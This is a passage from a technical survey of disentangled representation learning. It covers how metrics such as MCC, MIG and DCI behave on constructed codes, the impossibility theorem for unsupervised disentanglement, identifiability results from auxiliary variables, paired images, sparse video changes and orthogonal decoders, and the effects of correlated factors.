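Researchers who prove theorems about recovering factors most often use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on such theorems and related methods, and found that 25 relied on MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), for example, still uses MCC on synthetic data.

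To compute MCC, one correlates every latent dimension with every factor and ignores the signs. An algorithm then pairs each factor with a dimension of its own so that the correlations of the pairs add up to as much as possible, and MCC is their average:

MCC = (1/K) max over π of Σⱼ |corr(cⱼ, z_π(j))|

where π runs over all ways of assigning a different dimension to each factor. The pairing makes the order of the dimensions irrelevant, and correlations do not change when someone rescales a dimension. Ordinary correlation only measures straight-line relationships. A variant uses the ranks of the values instead, and gives 1 for any dimension that always rises, or always falls, with its factor.

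MCC can be quite high for an entangled code. If the objects' positions are independent, both dimensions of the household robot's code have an absolute correlation of about 0.71 with each position, so MCC is about 0.71.

### Where the labels come in

None of these scores can be computed from the images and the encoder alone. They need the factors at different steps:

| Score | Step that uses the factors | What the dataset must offer |
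|---|---|---|
| β-VAE and FactorVAE scores | Drawing batches with one factor fixed, and telling the classifier the right answer | New images on request, or a grid large enough to pick them from |
| MIG | Counting how often each latent value occurs with each factor value | A label for every image used |
| DCI and explicitness | Training the predictors, and measuring their errors on new images | Labels for training and test images |
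| MCC | Correlating each dimension with each factor | A numerical label for every image used |

The first row has the most demanding requirements. A complete grid such as dSprites contains plenty of images for every fixed value, but a sample from a large space of factors may not. Carbonneau and colleagues drew 20,000 points from a space of eight factors with ten bins each, or 100 million combinations. That was too few points for a variant of the FactorVAE score that fixes all factors except one, so even a perfect code scored below 1.

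Labelled photographs are enough in principle for the other three rows. The scores then cover only the labelled factors, and all others act as noise. Even on a controlled dataset, researchers sometimes leave a factor out, as Chen and colleagues did with shape in dSprites. Kim and Mnih acknowledged that the definition behind their score was better suited to synthetic data with independent factors than to most realistic datasets, and hoped for a reliable score that needs no labels. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) proposes such a score, because the true factors are often unavailable in applications.

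Researchers still use the older scores wherever the factors are known. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) reports the FactorVAE score and D. *GDLAM* compares its codes with seven known components of a robot's action, six for the movement of the end of the arm and one for the gripper.

### Testing the scores on hand-built codes

Which model ranks best often depends on the score used. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 β-VAEs with different settings on each of Cars3D and SmallNORB and ranked them by each score. Many pairs of rankings agreed only weakly, and some were partly reversed. This comparison cannot show which score is wrong, because nobody knows exactly how the dimensions of a trained network depend on the factors. Carbonneau and colleagues therefore defined codes by formula for their other experiments.

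Joshi and colleagues extended this approach in 2026. They draw factor values at random and compute the representation directly from them, with no images and no training, so any error in the result must come from the score. Most of their tests use five factors, 1,000 samples and five random seeds. The representations they test include clean copies of the factors, linear mixtures, versions with missing factors, versions with surplus dimensions, and random numbers.

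They want a score to have four properties. It should stay the same if the factors become more correlated but the encoder does not change. It should be 1 if the code contains every factor that can vary freely, and less if one is missing. Adding dimensions to the code should not affect the score if the code still recovers the same factors. A code unrelated to the factors should score about 0. No score they tested had all four properties.

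**Correlated factors.** MCC fails here in a way that one can calculate. Take three factors, of which c₂ and c₃ have correlation ρ, and the code (c₁, c₂ + εc₃, εc₂ + c₃) with ε between 0 and 1. Joshi and colleagues derive

MCC = ⅓ [ 1 + 2(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ) ]

With ε = 0.8, this is 0.85 for uncorrelated factors and 0.99 for ρ = 0.9, although the amount of mixing is the same. If two factors nearly always move together, a mixture of both correlates strongly with each. In the experiments, MCC for entangled codes rose as high as 0.97. The robot's z₂ is an exception because it depends on the difference between the two positions. As the positions become more correlated, z₂ shrinks towards zero and MCC falls towards 0.5.

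MIG errs in the other direction. Its score for a perfect code with at least five factors dropped from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose to 0.99. D was close to zero even for moderately mixed codes. Joshi and colleagues count that as an error because these codes still contain all the information, and a value near zero makes them look like noise. Someone testing the strict definition would have less reason to object, since the codes do violate it.

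MCC stayed at 1 even when only one of ten factors was left in the representation, because Joshi and colleagues average only over the matched pairs when there are fewer dimensions than factors. Their paper is inconsistent about D. According to the opening summary and a formal proposition, D stays at 1 however many factors are missing, but according to the descriptions of the experiments, it falls steadily as more go missing.

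The scaling of the importances may explain the difference. Suppose an encoder has a single dimension, which keeps the length of each rectangle and drops the width. With raw importances, which the proposition uses, the dimension has importance 1 for length and about 0 for width, so D = 1. If the importances must add up to 1 for each factor, as in the formulas above, the dimension has importance 1 for both, so D = 0. To interpret what a published D implies about missing factors, a reader therefore needs to know how the matrix was scaled or look at informativeness.

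A missing factor does no harm if the remaining factors determine it. D and R² gave the correct result when one factor was the cube of another, but none of the scores detected a factor that depended on two others together, as voltage does in the circuit.

D for a linearly entangled code rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many dimensions as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, although every dimension was still a mixture of factors. Perhaps some mixtures happened to lie close to a single factor, and the predictors relied on those. So a D of 0.8 from a model with far more dimensions than factors is weak evidence of disentanglement. MCC dropped for codes that spread each factor over several dimensions of its own, such as a sine and a cosine. It was about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor and about 0.65 with ten, even though every factor could be recovered. The strict definition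 also rejects these codes, so the lower value is a mistake only for someone who cares about modularity and not compactness.

Random codes with half as many dimensions as samples scored an MCC of 0.83. MCC uses the best match for each factor, and with few samples, some random dimension will correlate with the factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues estimate that the expected MCC for M random dimensions and n samples is at least about √(2 log M / n).

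They conclude that the ratio of dimensions to samples, M/n, determines the problem, and warn against MCC when this ratio exceeds 0.1. But their formula suggests that the sample size also matters separately. Next to the measured 0.83 they list a bound of 0.48, which the formula gives for 10 dimensions and 20 samples. For 500 dimensions and 1,000 samples, the ratio is the same but the bound is only 0.11. The result is a good reason to distrust MCC on a few dozen samples, but weaker evidence against using it on large ones.

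Joshi and colleagues' most useful advice, which requires no threshold, is to compute every score a second time for a random code with the same numbers of dimensions, samples and factors, and to report both values. When the factors are independent and the code has as many dimensions as factors, they consider MCC, D and R² all reliable. When the code has more dimensions than factors, they advise using several scores and comparing against codes with no extra dimensions. They base these recommendations on constructed codes with continuous factors. They did not test learned encoders or encoders with random output. They also did not test discrete factors, so their results don't cover a factor like shape in dSprites.

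For correlated factors they prefer R², the share of the factors' variance that a regression on the whole representation explains. It did not depend on the correlation and stayed near 0 for noise. But R² measures only explicitness, so it is 1 for both the robot's entangled code and a perfect one.

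## Unknown factors and what unlabelled data can determine

All of the scores start from a known list of factors. Without one, somebody has to decide which properties count as factors, and even then, an encoder trained without labels may be unable to distinguish the factors from a mixture of them.

### Choosing the list

The circuit of Joshi and colleagues shows the first problem in a case where all the physics is known. An ammeter, a voltmeter, a thermometer and a thermal camera record its state. Anyone can measure the ambient temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V separately, but two laws connect them:

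R = R₀ (1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = I · R

Here R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how strongly resistance rises with temperature. Suppose R₀ is 100 ohms at 20 degrees and α is 0.004 per degree. At 45 degrees the resistance is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.2 amperes requires 22 volts. Temperature and current determine resistance and voltage, so the pair (T, I) contains all the information in the list of four.

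Joshi and colleagues consider both lists valid. If a network has not learned Ohm's law but learns a feature that follows the voltage, that feature is correct, even though current and resistance determine the voltage. The appropriate level of description depends on the task and cannot be identified from the representation alone. The current matters for choosing a fuse, for example, and the voltage for choosing insulation.

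Lists of factors with the same length can also conflict, as the two descriptions of the rectangles did. Resistance and voltage describe the circuit as completely as temperature and current do, but an encoder that outputs temperature and current is entangled if the factors are resistance and voltage.

The statistics of the data might favour one list of factors over another. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* discusses this for the position of a ball on a field, which one can describe by two Cartesian coordinates or by a distance and a direction. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, the Cartesian coordinates are independent and the polar ones are not. The Cartesian coordinates can also take every combination of values, which the paper treats as a reason to prefer them even when the factors are dependent.

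But this preference depends on the shape of the field. The landing area for a discus is a wedge, where distance and direction can take every combination of values, so the same rule would choose the polar description. That would suit the judges, who measure distance, but not a groundskeeper who mows in straight strips. Independence has the same weakness, because a thermostat can make temperature and current in the circuit dependent without changing either of the two laws.

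### The impossibility theorem

Suppose that someone has settled on a list, and that its factors are continuous and independent. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that unlabelled data are still not enough. Their Theorem 1 concerns K > 1 factors whose joint density is a product, p(c) = p(c₁) · … · p(c_K). It states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the set of possible factor values onto itself, with two properties:

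- Every partial derivative ∂fᵢ/∂cⱼ is non-zero almost everywhere, so c and f(c) are completely entangled.
- f(c) has exactly the same distribution as c.

The simplest case has two independent factors, each with a standard bell-curve distribution. As with the household robot's code, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables with the same joint distribution:

z₁ = (c₁ − c₂)/√2 and z₂ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2

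Two rendering programs can produce the same images from different factors. The first samples c₁ and c₂ and renders the scene. The second samples z₁ and z₂, rotates them back by 45 degrees and passes the result to the same renderer. For example, the second program turns z = (0.71, 0.71) into c = (1, 0), so its image is identical to the one the first program renders from c = (1, 0). Each image has the same probability under both programs, so even with unlimited images, no one could tell which program made them. An encoder that recovers c₁ and c₂ is disentangled with respect to the first program but completely entangled with respect to the second.

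This argument relies on the round shape of the normal distribution. If the factors are uniform, their possible values fill a square, and a rotated square sticks out over the edges of the original. The proof gets around this in four steps:

1. Replace each factor value by the share of values that lie below it, which gives a uniform variable between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform variable into a standard normal one.
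3. Rotate the normal variables.
4. Undo the second step and then the first.

For example, two factors that are already uniform between 0 and 1 might have the values (0.9, 0.5). The corresponding normal values are (1.28, 0), the rotation turns them into (0.91, 0.91), and converting back gives (0.82, 0.82). If only the second factor changes, from 0.5 to 0.7, the result is (0.70, 0.90), so both new variables change. All the mixing comes from the rotation, because the other steps treat each factor separately. For more than two factors, Locatello and colleagues construct an infinite family of suitable matrices with no zero entries.

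Hyvärinen and Pajunen had published a similar result in 1999 for *independent component analysis* (ICA), the recovery of independent signals from mixtures of them, such as single voices from recordings of a crowded room. They showed that recovery is in general impossible when the mixing is nonlinear, although it is possible with linear mixing as long as at most one signal is normally distributed. Locatello and colleagues describe their own contribution mainly as explicitly constructing completely entangled alternatives.

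The theorem covers arbitrary ways of producing observations from factors, so it does not exclude the possibility that real images have some structure that rules out the entangled alternatives. But a method would then need the right assumptions about both the model and the data, called *inductive biases*. The theorem also does not strictly apply to dSprites, because its factors take discrete values and so have no density. Experiments are needed to determine how well unsupervised methods do on such datasets.

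### The study of 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues ran these experiments on 12,600 models, one for each combination of six methods, six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. The methods were all VAEs with different penalties, and all used the same network architecture with ten latent dimensions. The regularisation strength is the weight given to the penalty in training, like β in the β-VAE. The seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights. The datasets were dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and three versions of dSprites with random colours or backgrounds.

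All six scores except Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score ranked the models similarly on dSprites and two of its variants. They agreed only mildly on the other datasets. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores agreed especially closely, as did MIG and D.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% was due to the random seed, which is unrelated to the factors. In many cases, a lucky run with a poor setting beat an unlucky run with a good one.

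This would be a minor nuisance if users could recognise the good runs. Locatello and colleagues tried to do so with quantities that need no labels, including the reconstruction error and the training objective, but found no clear pattern. They also tried transferring settings. They picked the setting that scored best in one situation, used it with a new seed, and checked how often the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one:

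| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Random choice would achieve about 50%. Someone without labels cannot reach the 80.7%, because that requires scoring models on the target dataset. Someone who tunes a method on dSprites and then applies it to unlabelled photographs can expect, at best, the results in the right-hand column.

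The later tasks were to predict the factor values from the representation. On the dSprites variants, and to some extent on Shapes3D, models with higher disentanglement scores allowed more accurate predictions. That may only be because some of the scores also rise when a representation contains more information. To test whether disentanglement reduces the training data needed, Locatello and colleagues divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. They advise caution about this result, since few of their models were well disentangled, and they did not test other benefits such as interpretability.

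Unsupervised training did not reliably produce one dimension per factor on these datasets, even though their independent factors and complete grids made conditions nearly ideal. Results still varied between runs in 2026, when *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* reported an average D of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.30 for ten β-VAEs trained on Shapes3D.

### Additional observations that separate the factors

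Several groups have since proved that a network can recover the factors if it gets more information or has a restricted decoder. Each proof needs an assumption that excludes the rotated alternatives, so we can trust its guarantee for natural data only as far as the evidence supports that assumption.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use a second observed variable u, called an auxiliary variable, such as a class label, a time stamp or the previous measurement in a series. They assume that the factors are independent once u is known, and that u changes their distributions.

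Suppose a recording has two segments and u is the segment number. In the first segment, both factors have variance 1, and we cannot detect the 45-degree rotation. In the second, c₁ has variance 4 and c₂ still has variance 1. The rotated variables then have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent within the segment, and we can reject the rotated model. If only the means of the factors had changed, the covariance would have stayed at zero. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that when the factors are normally distributed and u shifts only their means, the mixing cannot be undone.

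Their general theorem allows any decoder that gives different codes different noise-free outputs. Each factor's distribution must belong to a broad class called the exponential family, and u must change the parameters of these distributions in sufficiently varied ways. For example, two factors whose means and variances both vary have four parameters, so the theorem requires at least five suitable values of u. Under some further smoothness conditions, the model recovers the factors, though their order may differ and each may be transformed separately.

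In a simulation with five factors and 40 segments, Khemakhem and colleagues' model reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a related model failed. They also applied it to brain scans of the hippocampus to estimate which regions influence which others. All but two of the estimated links were anatomically possible, and those two could be explained as indirect effects. This is encouraging but does not show that the model found the true factors. The published paper also claimed that the theorem covered discrete observations. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim, although their experiments suggest that recovery is possible for discrete observations too.

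Natural data often come with a candidate for u, such as the time stamps in a video or the caption of a photograph. Showing that the factors are independent given u is harder. If u is a person's age, for example, height and foot length are still correlated among people of the same age. A richer u might remove the dependence, but confirming this would require measuring the factors that the method is supposed to discover.

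### Pairs that share some factors

Another approach gives the network two related images at a time. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) consider pairs in which some factors keep their values and the others get new random ones. For instance, two frames from a video of a robot arm might differ only in one joint angle and the background colour.

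Such pairs reveal a rotation. If c₁ changes from 1 to 2 while c₂ stays at 0, both latent dimensions of the rotated code change, from (0.71, 0.71) to (1.41, 1.41). A model that must represent the difference between the two examples as a change in one dimension therefore cannot use the rotated code.

The theorem assumes independent continuous factors that all have the same distribution, a smooth and invertible decoder, and unlimited data. It also requires knowing how many factors changed within each pair, but not which ones. The factors that stay constant must vary enough from pair to pair. For each factor, there must be some chance that it is the only one that stays constant in both of two independently drawn pairs.

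This last condition excludes pairs in which only one of five factors changes. Each such pair shares four factors, and any two sets of four have at least three in common. At least two of the five factors would have to change for the theorem, as stated, to apply. This requirement fits poorly with the method's motivation, which is that only a few things change at once in natural scenes.

In practice the number of changed factors is unknown, so Locatello and colleagues estimate it separately for each pair:

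1. Encode both images and compute, for each latent dimension, the divergence between the two bell curves.
2. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence.
3. Treat every dimension below the threshold as shared, and replace its two bell curves by an average.
4. Train the decoder to reconstruct both images from the resulting codes.

If the divergences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 3.0 and 0.2, the threshold is 1.55 and the network treats only the fourth dimension as changed. A study of more than 15,000 models on five datasets, including the MPI3D photographs, reported that this method reliably produced disentangled representations. The representations were also useful for fairness, abstract reasoning and generalisation to shifted data, so the negative results with unsupervised models did not settle whether disentanglement is useful.

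These pairs came from datasets in which researchers could hold factors constant. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions of their theorem may not hold in practice. Counting the factors that changed between two frames of a street scene requires a list of factors, because wind moving every leaf on a tree could count as one change or as thousands.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) assumes that people know which factors a pair of images shares. Finding photographs of different people in the same glasses may be easier than inventing labels for styles of glasses. The paper also studies pairs labelled only with which image has the larger value of a factor, and datasets with labels for some of the factors.

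One definition splits disentanglement into two requirements. A latent dimension that should encode size is *consistent* if the size of the generated object never changes while that dimension stays fixed. It is *restricted* to size if changing that dimension alone changes nothing except the size. Neither requirement implies the other. For example, if size is stored redundantly, so that a second dimension can also change it, the first dimension may be restricted to size but is not consistent.

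Shu and colleagues derive rules for combining such guarantees. If one kind of pair ensures consistency for size and shape together, and another for shape and colour together, the two ensure consistency for shape alone. Consistency for each factor amounts to full disentanglement. The definitions do not require independent factors, and researchers can check an encoder's consistency with matched pairs instead of factor labels. This is therefore one of the few approaches that allow a partial test on photographs.

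However, the guarantees assume that every factor can be recovered exactly from the observation. This assumption fails even in dSprites, where a square looks the same after a quarter turn. It can also fail in photographs, where a table can hide a person's shoes. The two observations in each pair must also differ at random in everything they are not meant to share. If all the photographs of people in a certain pair of glasses come from one optician's shop, the network cannot separate the glasses from the lighting in the shop. Someone also has to name the glasses as a factor first, which brings back the problem of choosing the list of factors.

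Researchers can also create pairs artificially by cropping, rotating or recolouring a photograph, which is common in self-supervised learning. Sharma (2025), in *Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice*, shows that this can produce disentangled representations if the alterations change every factor. Common alterations do not meet this condition because they leave the object's class unchanged. For example, a cropped photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

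### Sparse changes in natural video

For changes over time, Klindt, Schott and colleagues checked part of the assumption on natural data in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020). They measured how much each object's horizontal position, vertical position and area changed from one time point to the next, using more than 300,000 transitions of object outlines from YouTube videos and recordings from self-driving car research. Most changes were small and a few were very large, a pattern known as *sparse*.

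They describe the size of a change Δ by a density proportional to

exp(−λ |Δ|^α)

where λ sets the scale and α the shape. With α = 2 this is the bell curve, and smaller values give sparser changes. The best fit to the videos was at about α = 0.5.

The shape determines whether a rotation is noticeable. A step of length 1 along one axis is as long as a diagonal step of about 0.71 along each of two axes. With α = 2, the sum of |Δ|^α is 1 for both steps, so they are equally likely. With α = 0.5, the sum is 1 for the step along the axis and 2 · √0.71 ≈ 1.68 for the diagonal step, so the diagonal step is less likely. In that case, a rotated model would turn the common steps into diagonal ones and no longer fit the data.

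Klindt and colleagues prove that a model that perfectly fits the pairs of frames recovers the factors up to their order and sign. This result is stronger than the others because it leaves no other unknown transformation of each factor. The theorem requires α below 2 and assumes that the factors change independently of one another, that the model has the correct α and λ, and that no two settings of the factors produce the same image.

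The measurements support only the first of these conditions. They also show that the factors depend on each other. For example, a person who walks towards the camera changes both position and apparent size. Each histogram covers a single factor, so large jumps in different factors could still coincide, as they do when the camera shakes and everything in the picture moves at once. When objects hide one another, it may be impossible to recover the factors from the image. Klindt and colleagues list most of these violations, and found in their experiments that the dependence between factors had no clear effect on disentanglement.

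Their method, SlowVAE, uses α = 1 because that simplifies the calculations. On dSprites images paired by artificial sparse steps, it reached a D of 0.65. When they made simple sprites move and grow like the objects in the YouTube videos, its D was only 0.19, and two competing methods also scored much lower. They suspect that the low scores are partly due to how the metrics treat shapes and angles.

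The method did better on silhouettes of pedestrians from the driving videos, with frames 0.15 seconds apart on average. Its MCC was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the pair method of Locatello and colleagues and 0.59 for an older ICA method. The shapes and movements were natural, but Klindt and colleagues had removed colour, texture and background, and the factors were position and size, which they could calculate from each silhouette. The experiment shows that natural motion can carry enough information to separate a few simple factors once someone has chosen them.

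### Restrictions on the decoder

The remaining approach uses single images and no extra information, but limits how the factors may affect the image. This limit can be expressed using the decoder's Jacobian, a matrix in which each column describes how all the pixels change when one factor increases slightly. Two columns are *orthogonal* if their pixel-by-pixel products add up to zero.

Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, starts from the distribution of the images that the decoder produces, called the *pushforward* of the latent distribution. If the latent dimensions are independent and the columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal, the density of these images is

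p(g(z)) = ∏ᵢ pᵢ(zᵢ) / sᵢ(z)

where g is the decoder and sᵢ is the length of column i. This length tells how strongly the image responds to dimension i. If the decoder stretches one dimension by a factor of two, the same probability spreads over twice the distance and the density halves.

Allen calls the model disentangled if this product separates into independent parts, one for each latent dimension. He proves that this happens exactly when, almost everywhere, the columns are orthogonal and each length sᵢ depends only on its own zᵢ. If the true process and the learned decoder both meet these conditions and produce the same distribution, the factors can be recovered up to order and sign, except in certain symmetric cases.

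The 45-degree rotation shows why such cases need an exception. If the true columns are orthogonal with lengths s₁ and s₂, the inner product of the two rotated columns is (s₁² − s₂²)/2. The rotation therefore violates orthogonality unless both factors affect the image equally strongly. In that case, if the factors are normally distributed, nothing else would reveal the rotation either.

Allen also uses these conditions to explain why VAEs separate factors at all, and why they do so unreliably. The encoder's bell curves usually have diagonal covariance matrices Σ, which researchers chose to save computation. At the optimum of training, in a VAE with normally distributed pixel noise of variance σ²,

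Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) · E[JᵀJ − C]

where J is the decoder's Jacobian, C is a term for the decoder's curvature, and E is the average over the codes for one image. JᵀJ is diagonal exactly when the columns are orthogonal. A diagonal Σ thus pushes the decoder towards orthogonal columns, but only on average and only in combination with C, so some runs can end up far from the ideal.

Experiments support this account. Allen trained VAEs on dSprites and found that MIG broadly increased with β when Σ was diagonal but showed no clear trend when Σ was not diagonal. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* replaced the diagonal Gaussians of a β-VAE with a more flexible distribution and left the rest of the training unchanged. The average D fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D.

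That paper, from June 2026, also defines factors by their orthogonality, but it requires every combination of factor values to be possible rather than requiring the factors to be independent. This excludes the rotation even when the two factors are equally strong. Suppose c₁ and c₂ each range from −1 to 1. The rotated variable z₂ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 reaches its maximum only when both factors are 1, and then z₁ can only be 0. Some combinations of z₁ and z₂ are therefore impossible, so the rotated variables do not qualify as factors. This may partly explain why VAEs trained on dSprites often separate horizontal from vertical position.

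A test of the theory used 720 networks trained on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Networks trained without the orthogonality constraint fitted the data well but did not recover the factors. Those trained with it often recovered them almost perfectly, and dependence between the factors made little difference.

The paper presents its result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but the result does not contradict the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which is about arbitrary decoders. Restricting decoders to orthogonal columns may not be enough by itself. Allen cites a 2022 proof by Buchholz and colleagues that such decoders are generally not identifiable. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* obtains a stronger result by adding conditions that its summary does not mention. For example, the decoder must behave regularly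 up to the edges of the factors' ranges, and the directions in which the factors act must not vary in a way that appears only when several factors change together.

Orthogonality is plausible for some rendered images. In Shapes3D, the colours of the floor, the wall and the object affect almost entirely different pixels, so the products are close to zero. In a photograph of a face, stronger light and lighter skin brighten the same pixels, so the two columns overlap heavily, yet most people would still call lighting and skin colour separate factors. Measuring the overlap properly would require a controlled dataset, with photographs of the same face in which only the light changes.

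## Dependent factors and definitions that drop independence

Suppose a dataset shows 100 pieces of fruit, which differ in two factors with two values each:

| | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Banana shape | 45 | 5 |
| Strawberry shape | 5 | 45 |

Half of the fruits have each shape and half have each colour, so each factor has an entropy of 1 bit. In 90% of cases the colour is the usual one for the shape. Someone who knows the shape therefore has only

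−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

of uncertainty left about the colour. Each factor thus carries 0.531 bits of information about the other.

An encoder that copies the shape into z₁ and the colour into z₂ meets the strict definition. But z₂ also carries 0.531 bits about the shape, because shape and colour are dependent. The mutual information gap (MIG) is the information the best dimension carries about a factor minus the information the second-best carries, so here it is 0.469 instead of 1.

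A worse code gets a higher MIG score if z₁ still records the shape but z₂ records whether the fruit has the usual colour for its shape. This z₂ is entangled, because it changes if either the shape or the colour changes alone. But z₂ on its own carries no information about shape or about colour, because nine out of ten bananas and nine out of ten strawberries have their usual colour. The gap is now 1 for shape and 0.531 for colour, so MIG rises to 0.766.

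Conditioning on the other factor fixes this. Among the bananas, z₁ has the same value for every fruit, so it gives no further information about colour, and I(z₁; colour | shape) = 0. In the copying code, z₂ meets the corresponding condition, I(z₂; shape | colour) = 0. In the other code, z₂ does not, because among the yellow fruits "usual colour" means banana and "unusual colour" means strawberry, so z₂ completely determines the shape.

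### Why the best-fitting model mixes dependent factors

The entangled code also suits an ordinary VAE, because its two dimensions are independent. With a factorised prior, a model generates images by drawing each latent dimension separately. If it used the copying code and drew each shape and each colour half of the time, a quarter of its images would show yellow strawberries, compared with one in twenty in the dataset. With the entangled code, it can draw each shape half of the time and the usual colour with a probability of 0.9, which matches the dataset's proportions exactly.

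Träuble and colleagues prove a general version for continuous factors. Their Proposition 1 assumes a fixed, factorised prior, dependent factors, and a smooth invertible map that turns the distribution of the factors into the prior. A model can then fit the data perfectly only if its representation is entangled. The argument has three steps:

1. In their setting, the model's shortfall in fit equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the factors and the distribution that the model implies for them.
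2. In a disentangled model, each factor depends on one latent dimension. The dimensions are independent under the prior, so the model implies independent factors.
3. The true factors are dependent, so the two distributions differ and the divergence is above zero.

The best disentangled model of the fruits falls short by 0.531 bits per image, which is the mutual information between the factors. Here a disentangled model fits worse than entangled ones, whereas in the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues it fits as well as they do.

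Träuble and colleagues use foot length and body height as their example. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average and follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, their sum and difference are independent. The sum describes a person's overall size, and the difference describes how long the feet are for that height. A VAE would fit best with dimensions like these two, although neither corresponds to foot length or height alone.

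To see whether this happens in practice, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D. They made one pair of factors dependent by drawing the training images with probabilities proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α puts the two factors on the same scale. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation, and σ is in units of the factors' range. Of the models, 2,880 were unsupervised and came from the same six methods that Locatello and colleagues had compared.

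The entanglement score measures how much two factors share latent dimensions. The method links each factor to each dimension and weights the link by the dimension's importance for predicting the factor. It then removes all links below a threshold and lowers the threshold until the two factors are connected. The score is the threshold at which this happens, so factors that share an important dimension score high.

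| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the two arm joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and small on the other two datasets. When Träuble and colleagues calculated the links from mutual information instead, the score for the dSprites pair rose from 0.14 to 0.34, but the score for the arm joints rose only from 0.49 to 0.54. The models had apparently mixed up the two joints even without a correlation, so adding one could not make the mixing much worse.

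On Shapes3D, they examined the model with the best D among the 180 trained with σ = 0.2. One of its dimensions changed size and orientation together, along the line of the correlation, and another changed them across that line. This is the same pattern as the sum and difference for feet and height. The model had separated the remaining factors well, so a score averaged over all factors can be high despite this problem.

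Even so, this model could reconstruct images of large objects at small angles, which had almost no chance of appearing in its training data. The codes for these images extended the grid formed by the codes of the training images. An entangled model may therefore handle combinations of factors absent from its training data, at least when both factors vary along a scale. However, this evidence comes from inspecting individual models.

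One of two remedies that Träuble and colleagues tested uses a few labels after training. They found the two dimensions that matter most for the correlated factors, fitted a regression to predict the factor values from those dimensions, and replaced the dimensions with the predictions. On Shapes3D with σ = 0.2, 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 reduced it to 0.15. A linear regression can fail for factors without a natural order, such as colour, or when the correlation involves more than two dimensions.

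The other remedy is to train on pairs of images that differ in one factor, using the method of Locatello and colleagues. When the changed factor was one of the two correlated factors, its new value had to fit the correlation, so the change was usually small. Many of these models still reached a perfect D. The theorem behind the method doesn't cover dependent factors or pairs that differ in only one factor, so the evidence is purely experimental. The remedy also requires pairs that may not occur in natural data. For example, photographs of a growing child differ in both foot length and height.

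### Whether a model should encode real correlations

One could object that the model is right to mix these factors. Tall people do have longer feet, and a model that considers every combination equally plausible is wrong about people. Träuble and colleagues give three replies:

- Correlations change between datasets. If the training images show only one sex and age group, a representation that separates foot length from height should transfer better to other groups.
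- Users may want to change one factor by itself, for example to generate a picture of someone with longer feet and the same height.
- A correlation with a protected attribute can lead to unfair decisions. In their experiments, a measure of unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation.

These are good reasons to give each factor its own dimension, but they don't justify ignoring how often each combination of factors occurs. A model could give each factor its own dimension and still capture these frequencies if its prior allowed the latent dimensions to be dependent. The two goals conflict in Proposition 1 only because it assumes a factorised prior.

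Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, calculated what a model gains and loses by using a correlation. They considered two factors with a correlation of 0.8 and one noisy measurement of each. A linear model with access to all the labels has to estimate both factors. If it only minimises its error, it estimates the first factor as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the measurement of the other factor. The second measurement helps to cancel the noise, but only while the correlation lasts. Funke and colleagues compared this model with two others, one with independent latent dimensions and one whose dimensions are independent once either factor is known:

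| Requirement, besides a small error | Variance explained at correlation 0.8 | Variance explained at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Independent dimensions | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Conditionally independent dimensions | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Using the correlation improved results by one percentage point while it held and worsened them by about three when it disappeared. The objection is therefore correct that a user who is sure the correlation will persist should keep it. But requiring independent dimensions gave poor results in both situations, even with full labels, because a dimension that closely follows foot length cannot be independent of one that closely follows height.

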